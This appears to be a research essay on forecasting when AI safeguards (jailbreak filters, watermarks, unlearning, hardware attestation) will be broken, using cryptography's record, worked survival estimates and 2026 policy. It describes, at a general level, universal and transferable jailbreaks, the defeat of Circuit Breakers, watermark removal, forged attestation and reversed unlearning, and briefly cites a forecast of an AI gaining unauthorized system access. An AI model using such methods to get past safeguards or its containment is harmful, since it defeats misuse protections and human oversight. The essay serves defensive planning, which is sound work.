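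A designer could in theory stop the removal attack by using a longer code, just as a longer key protects a cipher. But 128-bit security would need a code more than 2^24 tokens long, over 512 times the longest output of leading language models, which Wang and colleagues put at 2^15 tokens. Even with 2^17 tokens, the scheme could not exceed 75 bits of security against removal. An attack at that level would take 4,096 times as much computation as the first SHA-1 collision, so the removal attack could still be only a theoretical break, whereas detection is a practical one. Wang and colleagues think a practical version of the scheme may be possible for images, which leave more room for the code.

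In the same month, *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) proposed replacement codes that resist a wider range of edits. The security of these codes depends on a new conjecture, so a forecaster should compare them with new entries in a NIST competition rather than with AES.

### Arguments for and against using the record

The main argument for using the record is that attackers in both fields study a defence and adapt to it. Williams-King and colleagues draw six parallels between AI safety and computer security. They compare prompt injection to memory corruption, in which an attacker supplies data that a program treats as commands. Programmers have tried for decades to protect languages that allow memory corruption, yet it still accounts for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The lasting solution is to use a language that prevents it.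 Williams-King and colleagues conclude that a defender can't stay ahead when new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled designs, but don't say when that will happen.

Their examples come from software and networks, not ciphers. They give reason to expect frequent failures, but not a lifetime of two decades. The steady rate of flaws in OpenSSL, about one every 26 days, may be a better guide for a jailbreak filter than the lifetime of SHA-1.

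Rando and colleagues make the strongest case against forecasting from past security research. An attacker can give a language model any prompt, and one who has the weights can also retrain it. The defences don't rest on an accepted hard problem, so nobody can track progress on one as mathematicians do with factoring. According to their paper, people find better attacks than automated methods do, so a defence that withstands an automated test may fail against a person. AISI's automated attack of 2026 has since narrowed that gap. Models also change every few months, so few defences stay the same long enough for anyone to observe how long they last.

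Rando and colleagues also consider the opposite view, that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than errors in image recognition, because a classifier must tell cats from guacamole while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that the improvement is mostly against typical attacks, with little against the worst ones.

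The cryptographic data are thin as well, with only ten breaks on Gupta and Rana's list. The choice of reference class matters even more:

| Reference class | Cases | Unbroken after about a year |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known cryptographic schemes | 22 | 100% |
| Designs in NIST's 2017 competition | 69 | 70% |
| Trusted execution environments | 3 | 67% |
| Copy protection and music watermarks | 4 | 50% |

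A forecaster can get any answer from 50% to 100% without an arithmetic error, depending on the choice of reference class. This is a good reason to choose the class by its resemblance to the safeguard before looking up the failure rate. It is a weaker reason not to forecast, because anyone who relies on a safeguard already assumes something about how long it will last.

### Dated forecasts so far

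Few people have published dated forecasts of safeguard failure, and one of the clearest forecasts about jailbreaks was that they would be solved. In June 2024 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cited a new defence, Circuit Breakers, and said he expected jailbreaks to be a solved problem by the end of the year. Traders on the prediction market Manifold bet on whether three experts of similar standing would declare the problem solved by then, in a question titled *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*. By mid-December they put the chance at 4%.

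While the market was open, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks reported that three models using Circuit Breakers and related techniques had so far survived a jailbreaking contest with about 500 registrants. This observation was censored, because the models had not yet failed, and it covered only a short period. Sixteen months after Dalrymple's forecast, Nasr and colleagues defeated Circuit Breakers in every test case.

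Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) collected 16 people's forecasts of when an AI will get into systems outside its assigned environment. The median was November 2028, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from April 2027 to January 2031. The forecast concerns containment, which is not one of the four safeguards, but it gives a date and a range that people can check.

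*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published method. A model may behave safely in a small trial and still give dangerous answers once it handles billions of requests. The method estimates the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities to predict what will happen with far more queries. A company that knows its daily traffic could turn the result into a predicted date of failure. But the method extrapolates from a sample of queries, so it could miss attacks that use a new kind of query.

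### A forecasting procedure

The following procedure applies to any of the four safeguards:

1. Define the break as an event that an outsider can check, and include the attacker's budget. For example, a tester might have to get detailed answers to eight of ten forbidden questions with one method, in under 40 hours.
2. Choose the reference class that most resembles the safeguard, and a second one for comparison.
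3. Calculate the class's failure rate. Count the safeguards that have not failed, along with how long or how hard people have attacked them.
4. Adjust for the effort an attack takes and for help from AI. The adjustment may change how often attacks occur, how often they succeed, or both.
5. Give the chance of failure by several dates, with a range for each.
6. State what evidence would change the forecast, and by how much.

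The nearest reference class for a jailbreak defence is other machine-learning defences that faced adaptive attacks. The nearest for unlearning is earlier tamper-resistance methods that outsiders retested, and the obvious one for attestation is trusted chips. A watermark with a security proof belongs with new cryptographic designs, while one without a proof is closer to the watermarks used on recorded music.

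### A worked example

Suppose a company releases a new jailbreak defence and wants to know whether it will be broken within a year. All the inputs here are illustrative. A serious attack is one by skilled people who know the defence and adapt to it, and the defence is broken if they get past it reliably.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences and got past all of them. This doesn't prove that the next one will fail. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts by treating every possible survival rate as equally likely. If *s* of *n* defences have survived, the chance that the next one survives is

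(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = (0 + 1) / (12 + 2) = 1/14, or about 7%

The company also needs to know how soon a serious attack will come. Assume that half of defences meet one within six months, and that the rate is constant. A quarter then escape serious attack for a full year, and the other three-quarters each have a 1-in-14 chance of surviving. The share still standing is

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/14 = 0.304, or about 30%

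The same calculation gives the safeguard a 54% chance of surviving six months and a 13% chance of surviving two years, with a median lifetime of about 6.7 months. The calculation allows for only one serious attack. If more follow at the same rate and each has the same chance of success, the chance of surviving one year falls slightly, to 28%, and the chance of surviving two years falls further, to 8%.

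No scheme on Gupta and Rana's curve broke in its first year, so a forecast based on that curve would give the defence a 100% chance of surviving one year. A forecast based on NIST's 2017 entries would give it about a 70% chance. If the 12 defences are the right reference class, a company that used either figure would be much too confident.

The result depends more on the timing of attacks than on the exact count of past failures:

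| Time by which half of defences meet a serious attack | 1-in-14 chance of surviving it | 1-in-4 chance | 1-in-2 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13% | 30% | 53% |
| 6 months | 30% | 44% | 63% |
| 12 months | 54% | 63% | 75% |
| 24 months | 73% | 78% | 85% |

Carlini and others attacked 22 image defences in 2018 and 2020, and only two held. Adding these to the sample, for a total of 34 defences, raises the rule's estimate only slightly, from 1 in 14 to 1 in 12 (3/36), and one-year survival from 30% to 31%. But attackers may have picked defences they expected to break, which would make the sample too pessimistic.

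AI assistance could matter much more. If automated tools doubled the rate of serious attacks, half of defences would face one within three months and one-year survival would fall to 13%. If jailbreaks instead took more effort, as in the increase Davies describes from ten minutes to seven hours, and this halved the rate of serious attacks, one-year survival would rise to 54%. If an ordinary criminal could afford only half of the successful attacks, 65% of defences would go a year without being broken by an attack within that budget.

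For a chatbot that its developer can patch, a better measure may be the share of time during which a known attack works. At the attack rate assumed above, an attack would succeed about every nine months. If each patch took 18 days, as with Fable 5, and restored the safeguard's original strength, a known attack would work about 6% of the time. Attacks that the developer never learns about would add to that.

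The forecast should change as results come in. If the next five defences all survived serious attacks, the rule would put the chance of surviving one at 6/19, or 32%, and one-year survival would rise to 49%. The best-defended commercial systems, such as Fable 5, may already belong in a separate reference class, since most of the 12 defences were single layers. Recording when outsiders first mount a serious attack on each new system would improve the forecast most, because the six-month figure is a guess.

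### Warning signs

Most of the well-known schemes gave some warning before they failed, and similar signs could show that an AI safeguard is weakening.

| Sign | Precedent in cryptography | Equivalent for an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a weakened version | A collision in 40 of SHA-1's 80 steps, a year before the theoretical break | A jailbreak that works with one layer of defence switched off |
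| Break of one component | A collision in MD5's compression function, eight years before one in MD5 | An attack that beats the input classifier alone |
| Falling attack cost | DES search machines, from a $20 million design to a $250,000 machine | Fewer expert hours per jailbreak, or cheaper equipment for reading a chip's memory |
| Break of a close relative | MD4 collisions in 1996, eight years before those in MD5 | An attack that carries over from another model |
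| New general method | Differential cryptanalysis, which broke Snefru within about a year | Automated searches for jailbreaks |
| Repeated repairs | Larger parameters for Rainbow after each attack | A series of patches that each block one technique |

Attacks carry over between AI models more readily than between most ciphers. Carlini and others optimised a nonsense string to make a small open model comply with harmful requests. According to Cakar, such strings then worked on other models 20% to 80% of the time. A successful attack on any widely available model is therefore a reason to retest the others at once.

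Signs can also be false alarms. A forecaster who treated every sign as decisive would have abandoned AES and SHA-2, two of the best schemes available.

A lack of warning signs is more dangerous, and there were few before SIKE was broken. The watermark based on error-correcting codes gave similar false reassurance. Gunn and others had trained a neural network to tell marked images from unmarked ones, and it failed. Wang and colleagues later used mathematics instead of a trained classifier and, with some settings, detected the mark every time. A lack of warning signs should therefore reduce the estimated risk only in proportion to how many capable people have tried to break the safeguard and how many different methods they used.

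## Planning for safeguards that will fail

The cryptographic scheme SIKE was broken with hardly any warning. An AI safeguard could fail as suddenly, so anyone who relies on one has to plan its replacement before there is any sign of trouble. Mosca's inequality tests whether such a plan is fast enough. In its original cryptographic form, protection fails if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is how long the data must stay secure, *y* is how long it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* is how long it will be until the encryption can be broken.

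### Mosca's inequality for AI safeguards

For an AI safeguard, *x* becomes the time for which protection must last after the company last applies the safeguard.

| Safeguard | *x*, how long protection must last | *y*, time to replace it | *z*, time until a practical break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak defence | About zero, because a refused request leaves an attacker nothing to store | Days to weeks | Hours to months of serious testing |
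| Watermark | As long as anyone needs to identify the content | Short for new content; old content keeps the old mark | A little under two years for four older media systems |
| Unlearning | Until outside defences can cope with the capability | No replacement for copies already released | Days for a well-equipped laboratory, perhaps months for an amateur |
| Attestation | About zero for a live check | About nine years | Three years or less |

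If a court needs to identify an AI-generated photograph five years after somebody made it, *x* is five years. If *z* is two years, *x* alone exceeds it, even if the company can switch to a new watermark overnight. For a released model, *y* has no useful value, and the test is whether *x* exceeds *z*.

Jailbreak defences need a different test, which is whether an AI company can fix a hole in its filter before an attacker can use it to do serious harm. A hospital can start replacing its encryption while the old scheme still works, but the company usually starts its repair only after somebody has found the hole.

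Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company takes ten days to notice a jailbreak and five more to train and install a new classifier. Someone who needs 60 days of the model's help to make a weapon gets at most 15. But someone who needs only two days of help to break into a corporate network can finish and still have 13 days to attack others. Cutting the repair time to one day would only reduce the exposure from 15 days to 11, because noticing the jailbreak would still take ten.

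If fully replacing a flawed attestation chip takes nine years, the exposure lasts about 220 times as long as the classifier's 15 days. Retiring chips sooner would be expensive. Suppose each design fails three years after its release and the manufacturer sells it for two years. A data centre that buys on the last day of sales would have to retire its chips after one year. Spreading their price over one year instead of six multiplies the annual cost by six. A government that wants to verify an agreement should therefore assume that attestation may already have failed, and arrange seals and inspections from the start.

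### Expiry dates and standards

An expiry date ends the approval of a safeguard unless somebody shows that it still works. The DES standard had a milder requirement, a review every five years. NIST renewed DES in 1993, the same year that a cryptographer published the design for a $1 million machine that could find a key in hours. A review can easily become a formality when many people depend on the safeguard.

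The right interval between reviews depends on how fast safeguards of that kind fail. If a reviewer accepts a 10% chance that the safeguard has already failed by the review date, a well-known cryptographic scheme with a 24% chance of breaking in ten years would need a review after 3.8 years. At the same threshold, the jailbreak defence in the earlier worked example, which had a 30% chance of lasting a year, would need one after about a month. The EU's code on marking AI-generated content has a two-year review interval, which is about the median lifetime of the older media systems, so a watermark with a similar median lifetime would have roughly an even chance of failing before the review.

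Deadlines can also slip, as NIST's deadline for SHA-1 signatures did by three years. An expiry date on a safeguard does harm if a company responds by switching the safeguard off without replacing it, so it is safer to put the date on the permission to run the model.

Legislatures take too long to rewrite a law each time a method fails. A law can instead require a function, such as making AI-generated content detectable, and leave the method to a standard that experts can update. In US policy on quantum-resistant encryption, for example, an executive order sets deadlines and NIST standards specify the algorithms. Article 50 of the EU AI Act similarly leaves the choice of watermark to a code of practice.

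A company can follow an approved method after somebody has broken it and still comply. A standards body therefore needs the power to suspend a method between reviews. The Internet Engineering Task Force's ban on the cipher RC4 shows this is possible, although browsers and servers could already use AES instead.

### Replacements prepared in advance

NIST prepared SHA-3 in case SHA-2 failed, but most users have never needed it. The main objection to preparing a backup is the cost if nobody uses it. For a chatbot, a company can prepare one at modest cost by training a second classifier on different data and keeping it out of service so that attackers cannot practise against it.

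Keeping a spare safeguard secret means that few people test it, so a weak design can look strong, as happened with GGH signatures. The spare may also share the original's flaw, as the repaired version of NTRUSign did.

Installing a replacement safeguard takes skill. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that developers run drills before release to learn how quickly they can respond to a new jailbreak.

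### Layers that fail together

If three layers of defence each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. Cryptographers rely on the same reasoning when they combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. But the calculation is badly wrong if some attacks defeat every layer at once.

In the table below, each layer still stops 90% of attacks when tested alone. The rows differ only in the share of attacks that use a trick that every layer is vulnerable to. Against other attacks, the layers fail independently.

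| Attacks that beat every layer | Success against two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.82% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.26% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

With a 5% share, attackers get past three layers 50 times as often as they would if the layers failed independently, and a fourth layer adds almost no protection. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because every layer performs the same in all three rows, so a developer has to test the layers together.

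Filters are likely to share weaknesses when one company trains them all on similar artificial conversations. A single method can also defeat filters from different companies, as AISI's automated attack did with Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier. Hardware safeguards can fail together too, since a forged Intel report also defeated Nvidia's attestation check.

Different kinds of safeguards are more likely to fail independently. An attacker with a one-in-1,000 chance per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. Adding another text filter may not help much, but banning the account after 20 suspicious attempts cuts the chance to about 2%, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

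### Paying for attacks and disclosing them

Companies can pay outsiders to find breaks before criminals do. The $10,000 prize for finding a DES key and the public contest to break SDMI's music watermarks both produced evidence missing from the designers' own tests. Anthropic's jailbreak bounties produce the same kind of evidence about classifiers.

Clymer and colleagues propose also using the money to buy jailbreaks. Their hypothetical developer rewards people who report jailbreaks and buys others on black markets when an amateur attacker, defined as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, could afford them. The purchases take some jailbreaks out of circulation, and the developer learns what an attack costs. But they may also encourage people to produce more jailbreaks for sale, and a seller can keep a copy.

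A bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence that a safeguard is strong, because the best attackers may not have taken part. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring testers for their skill at evading safeguards, paying them large sums for success, and making sure they have no other financial stake, such as shares in the company. Testers should also have at least the resources and information that attackers would.

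Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the developer about a flaw privately and delays publication so that the developer can repair it. Intel had about seven months to prepare for Foreshadow, and HAWK's designers learned of Anthropic's attack the month before it was published. During the delay, users remain exposed without knowing it, and someone else may find the same flaw. The method works best when a repair takes days or months. Replacing a chip would take longer than any reasonable delay, and a developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

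### Triggers for withdrawing a model

A trigger commits a company to withdraw a model when the effort needed to attack it falls below a stated threshold. NIST already applies a similar rule to encryption by requiring at least 112 bits of security for new data. If somebody found an attack on an approved scheme that took only 2^100 operations, the scheme would no longer qualify, even though nobody could run the attack in practice.

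For a jailbreak defence, the threshold could be the average number of hours a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak. Suppose the minimum acceptable average is 40 hours. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate, they must spend a combined 120 hours without success before the developer can be 95% confident that the average is at least 40. Fifteen testers could do that in one working day. A threshold of 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours of testing, and a developer who updates the filter every day would need a very large team to test one version for that long.

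The threshold also has to allow for the time that withdrawal takes. If the hours needed for an attack halve every two months and withdrawal takes a month, the threshold should be about 41% above the minimum acceptable figure. This margin doesn't cover a sudden drop, such as when someone publishes a jailbreak that anyone can copy.

Companies will be reluctant to withdraw a profitable model over a disputed measurement, so it helps to agree on a definition beforehand. In June 2026, for example, the US government and Anthropic had no common threshold to settle their dispute over Claude Fable 5.

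### A safety case based on attackers' effort

We can't tell how much harm a jailbreak would cause just from the number of hours it takes. Clymer and colleagues connect the two in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. In their hypothetical example, an AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, and its developer has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm to an acceptable amount.

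The developer first asks experts to write requests that an attacker would probably make. Testers try to get answers from the protected assistant, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. The results give a curve for each tester that shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time. Testers keep their accounts when they trigger a ban, but the developer adds the time that a real attacker would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

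An "uplift model" then converts the extra time into risk. The expected annual harm is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that somebody who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

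Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by making attackers take longer. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days with the unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some people will give up before then.

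Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs answers to 300 requests, makes five a day, and then has a 30% chance of success. Without safeguards, the project takes 60 days, and 40% of those who try are willing to work that long. If ten attackers try each year, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If evading the safeguards adds a fifth of a day per request, the project takes 120 days. If only 10% of attackers are willing to work that long, the expected number of successes falls to 0.3. If 0.1 successes a year would have happened without any AI, the assistant adds 0.2 a year with safeguards, compared with 1.1 without them.

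A universal jailbreak that takes one day to find would undo nearly all of this. The attacker would spend that day once, instead of spending time on a jailbreak for every request, and finish in 61 days. Average hours per answer and hours per universal jailbreak are therefore very different measures.

The developer can also use the model to estimate how long it has to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which attackers start at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk rose gradually because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. With the example's settings, it took three months to exceed the acceptable level. The hypothetical developer updates its filters every 24 hours and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within one month, by restricting access if necessary, so its plan passes.

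Both periods are illustrative, and the three months depend on assumptions that may be too optimistic. The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. It also covers projects that take weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats, where an attacker could do serious harm before the developer responds, as an open problem. More threats may become that fast as better AI does more of an attacker's work. The uplift model also depends heavily on expert guesses about attackers, and Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

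### Time for outside defences

Developers can reduce *p*(*t*) by adding safeguards, and other people can reduce *D*, the damage from a successful attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that society should prepare for harmful AI capabilities to spread, because controlling AI systems will become less practical over time. In 2020, the computing needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The more developers can afford a given capability, the more likely it is that one of them will release it without safeguards.

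Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. A company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding employees' contact details. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting who has access to secret files. If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones can reduce the value of what they steal.

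A temporary safeguard therefore needs to last until outside defences are ready. If software companies need six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, a safeguard that holds for eight months gives them enough time, but one that holds for two does not. The delay has little value if nobody uses it to prepare. Judgements about safeguards can also become outdated quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* listed unlearning among the safeguards that were harder to undo, but later tests reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples.

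A company that expects its filter to fail may use that as an excuse to spend less on it, or to release a model early and promise to repair it later. Adaptation makes this more tempting because the developer earns money from the model while hospitals, banks and software companies pay for much of the adaptation. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer might argue that its model strengthens society's defences enough to be safe on balance, despite some misuse. That could be true, but the developer would have a strong incentive to overestimate the benefit.

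The objection justifies putting conditions on the plan. A developer should count only outside defences that already work, and should show before release that the safeguards meet the required level. Clymer and colleagues include the second condition, since their developer may not release an assistant whose estimated risk is too high. Refusing to plan would leave users with the same weak filter and no replacement.

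### Review and replacement rules in late 2026

The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets some of the clearest review schedules. It is separate from the code on marking AI-generated content. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. They also agree to explain to the EU's AI Office why each model's risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. They must normally update the explanation every six months for their most capable models, and for any model if something seriously undermines it.

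The duty to update after a serious change matters more than the fixed dates, because the jailbreak defence in the earlier worked example had nearly an even chance of failing within six months. Under the code, safeguards should also withstand jailbreaks and retraining, but there is no fixed deadline for replacing one that fails.

The White House accord of September 2026 has no force of law, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and give a board committee oversight. The internal team and the committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

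The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. None of these is a deadline for completing an audit or repairing a broken safeguard.

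Companies' frameworks have been more specific about repairs, but not about numbers. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to show that it could find and fix jailbreaks of its more dangerous models quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in catastrophic risk. Competition can also weaken a safeguard that nobody has broken. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged the adjustment.

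In November 2026 Anthropic applied something like a trigger before release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this delay was not a response to any particular incident.

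The pause delayed some launches, which is evidence that companies will not always release first and repair later. But Anthropic chose the standard and will decide when its classifiers meet it, and rivals can still release their own models. Amodei has called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. To apply such a law to misuse, a regulator would need to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, as well as the model's capabilities, and repeat the measurement after release.
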